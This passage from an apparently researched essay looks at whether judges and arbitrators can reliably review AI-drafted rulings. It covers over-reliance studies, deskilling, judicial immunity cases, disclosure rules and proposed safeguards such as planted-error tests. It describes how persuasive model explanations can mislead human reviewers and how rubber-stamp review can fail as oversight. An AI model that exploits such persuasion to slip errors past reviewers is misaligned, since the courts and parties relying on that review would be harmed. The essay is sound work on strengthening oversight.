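| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

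Palod and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's working or a one-sided argument makes people more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full working accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately as people who saw both sides. The effects on wrong answers could also be chance. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of them by 4 percentage points and the two-sided one lowered it by 7, but each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of at least √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or 7 points.

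Every group accepted about half the wrong answers, which is more worrying. Knowing the subject seemed to help more than any explanation. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 47 per cent for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. Few participants knew a solution, so the 80 per cent figure is rough.

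People were also poor judges of which explanations were informative. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, but the model's actual working only 56.5 per cent of the time. A different model had written the one-sided argument afterwards.

A draft award is a one-sided argument for its own result. An arbitrator could ask the model for the best case against the draft, which takes little effort and may help. But Dierking and colleagues showed that training a model towards one side can make it worse at arguing the other, so a weak counter-argument doesn't prove that the draft is right.

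### How past errors and shared values affect trust

Reviewers also learn from the mistakes they have seen. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

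The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to lower bids more than failures on harder ones, but the difference wasn't significant (23 cents compared with 25). If the failure rate stayed the same, a tool that failed half the time would be worth 20 cents less per attempt than one that failed a tenth of the time. Bids fell by only 6 cents, so people perhaps didn't react strongly enough. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids also reflected how well they thought they could do that.

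This could be a problem for courts when a model is usually right. A model that is right in 95 per cent of cases has a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of producing twenty correct drafts in a row, and a judge may then read the next one less carefully. That is only a plausible extension of the experiment, which measured people's willingness to use a tool, not how closely they check its work.

A reviewer may also trust a draft more if its reasoning is based on values she shares. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The first recommended the decision the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same decision for other reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite decision.

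Participants chose to ask the third adviser 40 per cent of the time, the first 31 per cent and the second 29 per cent. Shared reasons seemed to attract people more than a shared verdict. But the researchers recorded which adviser people preferred, not whose advice they accepted. They also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, and could have been wrong. Someone who values kindness above success might still skip a friend's party to prepare for work, and would then have agreed with the adviser they had classed as disagreeing.

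Participants no longer preferred the third adviser when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They also became more reluctant to use any adviser as the AI's role grew, choosing none 12 per cent of the time for advice, 27 per cent for drafting a message and 38 per cent for acting on their behalf. People who are this wary of delegating to AI in their own lives may also object when a judge does it.

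### Deciding before reading the draft

One way to limit anchoring is to make people form a view before they see the machine's. In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions" like this one, which interrupt quick acceptance, can reduce over-reliance on AI. Palod and colleagues object that participants in such studies may be able to check answers themselves, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the AI's explanations. They also cite later work by Bo, Wan and Anderson, who tried several ways to improve people's use of language-model advice. These reduced over-reliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more good advice.

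A judge who reads a draft ruling first can't find out afterwards what she would have decided without it. If she first writes down the result she expects and her main reasons, she can compare them with the draft and check the file where they differ. Writing this note takes far less time than writing a ruling, and the court could use the notes to count how often judges abandoned their first view after reading a draft. On old cases with a clear legal error, it could also check whether they were right to do so.

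However, a judge who has written down her first answer may defend it too stubbornly. That is one possible reason the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial gained so little from GPT-4. No study has directly tested this method on judges with drafted rulings, either. The method is a sensible precaution against anchoring, but it may not lead to more correct rulings.

### Does the skill of checking fade?

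Hartzog and Silbey's worry about lost expertise applies to reviewers too. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study of Polish doctors, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

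The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed between the two periods. The researchers stressed this limitation and called for more research, according to a press release on Scimex.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

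The results for the experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall of about 5 points. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial wasn't randomised either, and it counted polyps by size instead of counting confirmed adenomas, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together they give reason to worry about loss of skill but don't establish that it happens.

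Judges might be more or less vulnerable to losing their skills than doctors who look for polyps. Reading a contract is slower than spotting a polyp on a moving image, but a judge is less likely to learn what she missed. A court could test this by withdrawing its drafting tool for a month and comparing judges' unaided rulings with those they wrote before they had it.

### When a review rule protects a bad tool

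A rule that requires human review can also do harm. A court that would never let an untested model decide cases may accept the same model if a judge has to approve each draft. If judges then approve nearly every draft, the rule has made the model acceptable without improving the decisions. It also lets the court and the vendor easily answer complaints by saying that a person checked the result.

Some rules require reviewers to catch problems that they can't see in a single case. New York's court system tells staff to review AI-produced content for unfair bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*. A judge may notice an offensive stereotype in a draft. But if a model awards small businesses $2,000 less than large ones on average, she can't tell from one draft, because the gap only shows up across many cases.

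The best reply is that courts can measure how well review works and improve it. A court could take a model's draft decisions in 80 closed cases, plant one serious mistake in each of 40, and ask judges to review them all without telling them which had been changed. If the judges caught 24 of the 40 mistakes, the detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 8 points. The court would also need to count how often judges rejected sound drafts, since a judge who rejected everything would catch every mistake.

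Qazi and colleagues did something similar when they planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions to doctors, so review can be measured. How to improve it is less clear, because those doctors had just completed training on how to evaluate a model's answers. The reply does show that review rules can be more than a formality. But it only helps in courts that run the test, and there is no sign that the courts now trying drafting tools have done so.

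### Who answers for a mistake

Some errors will get past any reviewer, and in the United States the judge is formally responsible for them. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that interim guidance for the federal courts reminds judges that they "are accountable for all work performed with the assistance of AI" and warns them against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that a judge can't blame a clerk or intern for errors any more than a lawyer can blame a paralegal.

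A judge can be responsible for a ruling and still be immune from a lawsuit by the losing side. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued a Nevada judge, Mari Parlade, over rulings in his divorce. She had rejected five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a required phrase. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the phrase was there but not in capital letters, and he took the oversight as proof that the judge had relied entirely on AI. That is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk could make the same mistake. Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought wasn't a judicial act, so the judge's usual immunity didn't apply.

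A federal court dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, a suit against a judge accused of using AI to make a decision, in August 2026. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function". Judicial immunity covers such acts even if the judge made an error, acted maliciously or exceeded her authority. The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the claim that she did.

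Under this case, someone who suspects that AI made a ruling must therefore appeal or ask a higher court for an order, instead of suing the judge for damages. The court didn't approve of such rulings. There is a good reason to bar these lawsuits, since judges who feared them might favour whichever side was more likely to sue, but barring them leaves appeal as the main protection.

Appeals can correct mistakes that are easy to see. A Georgia court overturned a divorce decree after discovering that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law, according to the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. The parties, not the judges' staff, pointed out the errors in Wingate's and Neals's orders. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but it is much harder to show that a judge gave a witness too little weight by following a model's draft.

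### Why undisclosed use defeats an appeal

A losing party who claims that a model made the decision needs evidence that someone used one. In LaPaglia v. Valve, John LaPaglia, a consumer, asked a federal court to set aside an arbitration award in favour of Valve, which runs the Steam games store. He argued that his agreement promised a decision by a neutral arbitrator, and that the arbitrator had outsourced the job to AI. He pointed to factual claims in the award that were not in the evidence, including one about horror elements in Roblox, a children's game. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT about one paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI had written it. Valve replied that this was his only evidence from a 27-page award.

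ChatGPT's opinion on whether AI wrote the award is weak evidence. Suppose AI wrote one award in five, and a detector flags 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the ones people wrote. People would have written half of the flagged awards. The unsupported facts are better evidence that something went wrong, but people also add facts from memory. LaPaglia couldn't strengthen his case much without the arbitrator's drafts or a record of the tools the arbitrator used.

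The court dismissed the case in December 2025 because that kind of federal case requires a dispute worth more than $75,000, and this one wasn't, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). The court didn't rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether he was allowed to. The AI Arbitrator's claims limit is well below $75,000, so its users would usually have to bring such a challenge in a state court.

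Appeal judges can be just as uncertain about how AI was used in a case. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a Texas voting case whose trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI on parts of an election-law case. The appeals court said it was unsure whether he meant this case, and added that the public must not think that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. The trial judge had already discussed generative AI in connection with the same trial in an article, *Judging AI* (2025). The appeals court had no record showing whether he had only tried AI on the case or had relied on it for the ruling.

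Undisclosed use of a model does the most damage to appeals on questions of fact. Appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings because she heard the witnesses. If a model wrote the findings and she only skimmed them, the deference isn't justified, but the appeal court will defer anyway without knowing this. A higher court can still correct a mistake of law, whoever wrote it.

Rules on disclosing AI use are patchy. The federal guidance only suggests that users consider whether to disclose it. One in three federal judges allows AI in chambers and one in four has no official policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). The American Arbitration Association's stricter guidance requires arbitrators to tell the parties which tools they use, Bloomberg Government reports.

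Disclosing only that a judge used AI wouldn't help much, because that could mean anything from fixing commas to copying a verdict. It might also encourage every losing party to appeal. A court could instead keep the model's draft and the judge's changes, and release them if a party shows good reason. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, Senator Grassley asked for a simpler record, urging Judges Wingate and Neals to put their withdrawn orders back on the public docket. But judges may think less freely if they expect the parties to read their early drafts.

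### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Some evidence supports giving reviewers sources they can check. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. This supports linking each statement in a draft award to the email or clause behind it. Choosing reviewers who could decide the case unaided is also reasonable. The evidence is weaker for having reviewers decide first and for asking for both sides, but a court could easily try both and measure the results.

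Showing people the model's confidence may not improve their decisions. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores helped people match their trust to the AI's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Among answers given with the same confidence, people still couldn't tell which were right.

Courts also rely on training, which New York requires of all judges and staff. One judge told Law360 that courts had been "woefully deficient" at training (*As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*). In a trial in Pakistan, training changed how judges used JudgeGPT, but the trial didn't test whether they became better at catching errors.

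A second reviewer, like the one Wingate now requires, may add little if both reviewers start from the same persuasive draft, because they are then likely to make the same mistakes. The second reviewer should therefore read the file before the draft.

Many current systems require a judge to edit or sign each draft, but this requirement has the least evidence to support it. The parties can see from the signature whose decision to appeal against, but not whether the judge read the evidence.
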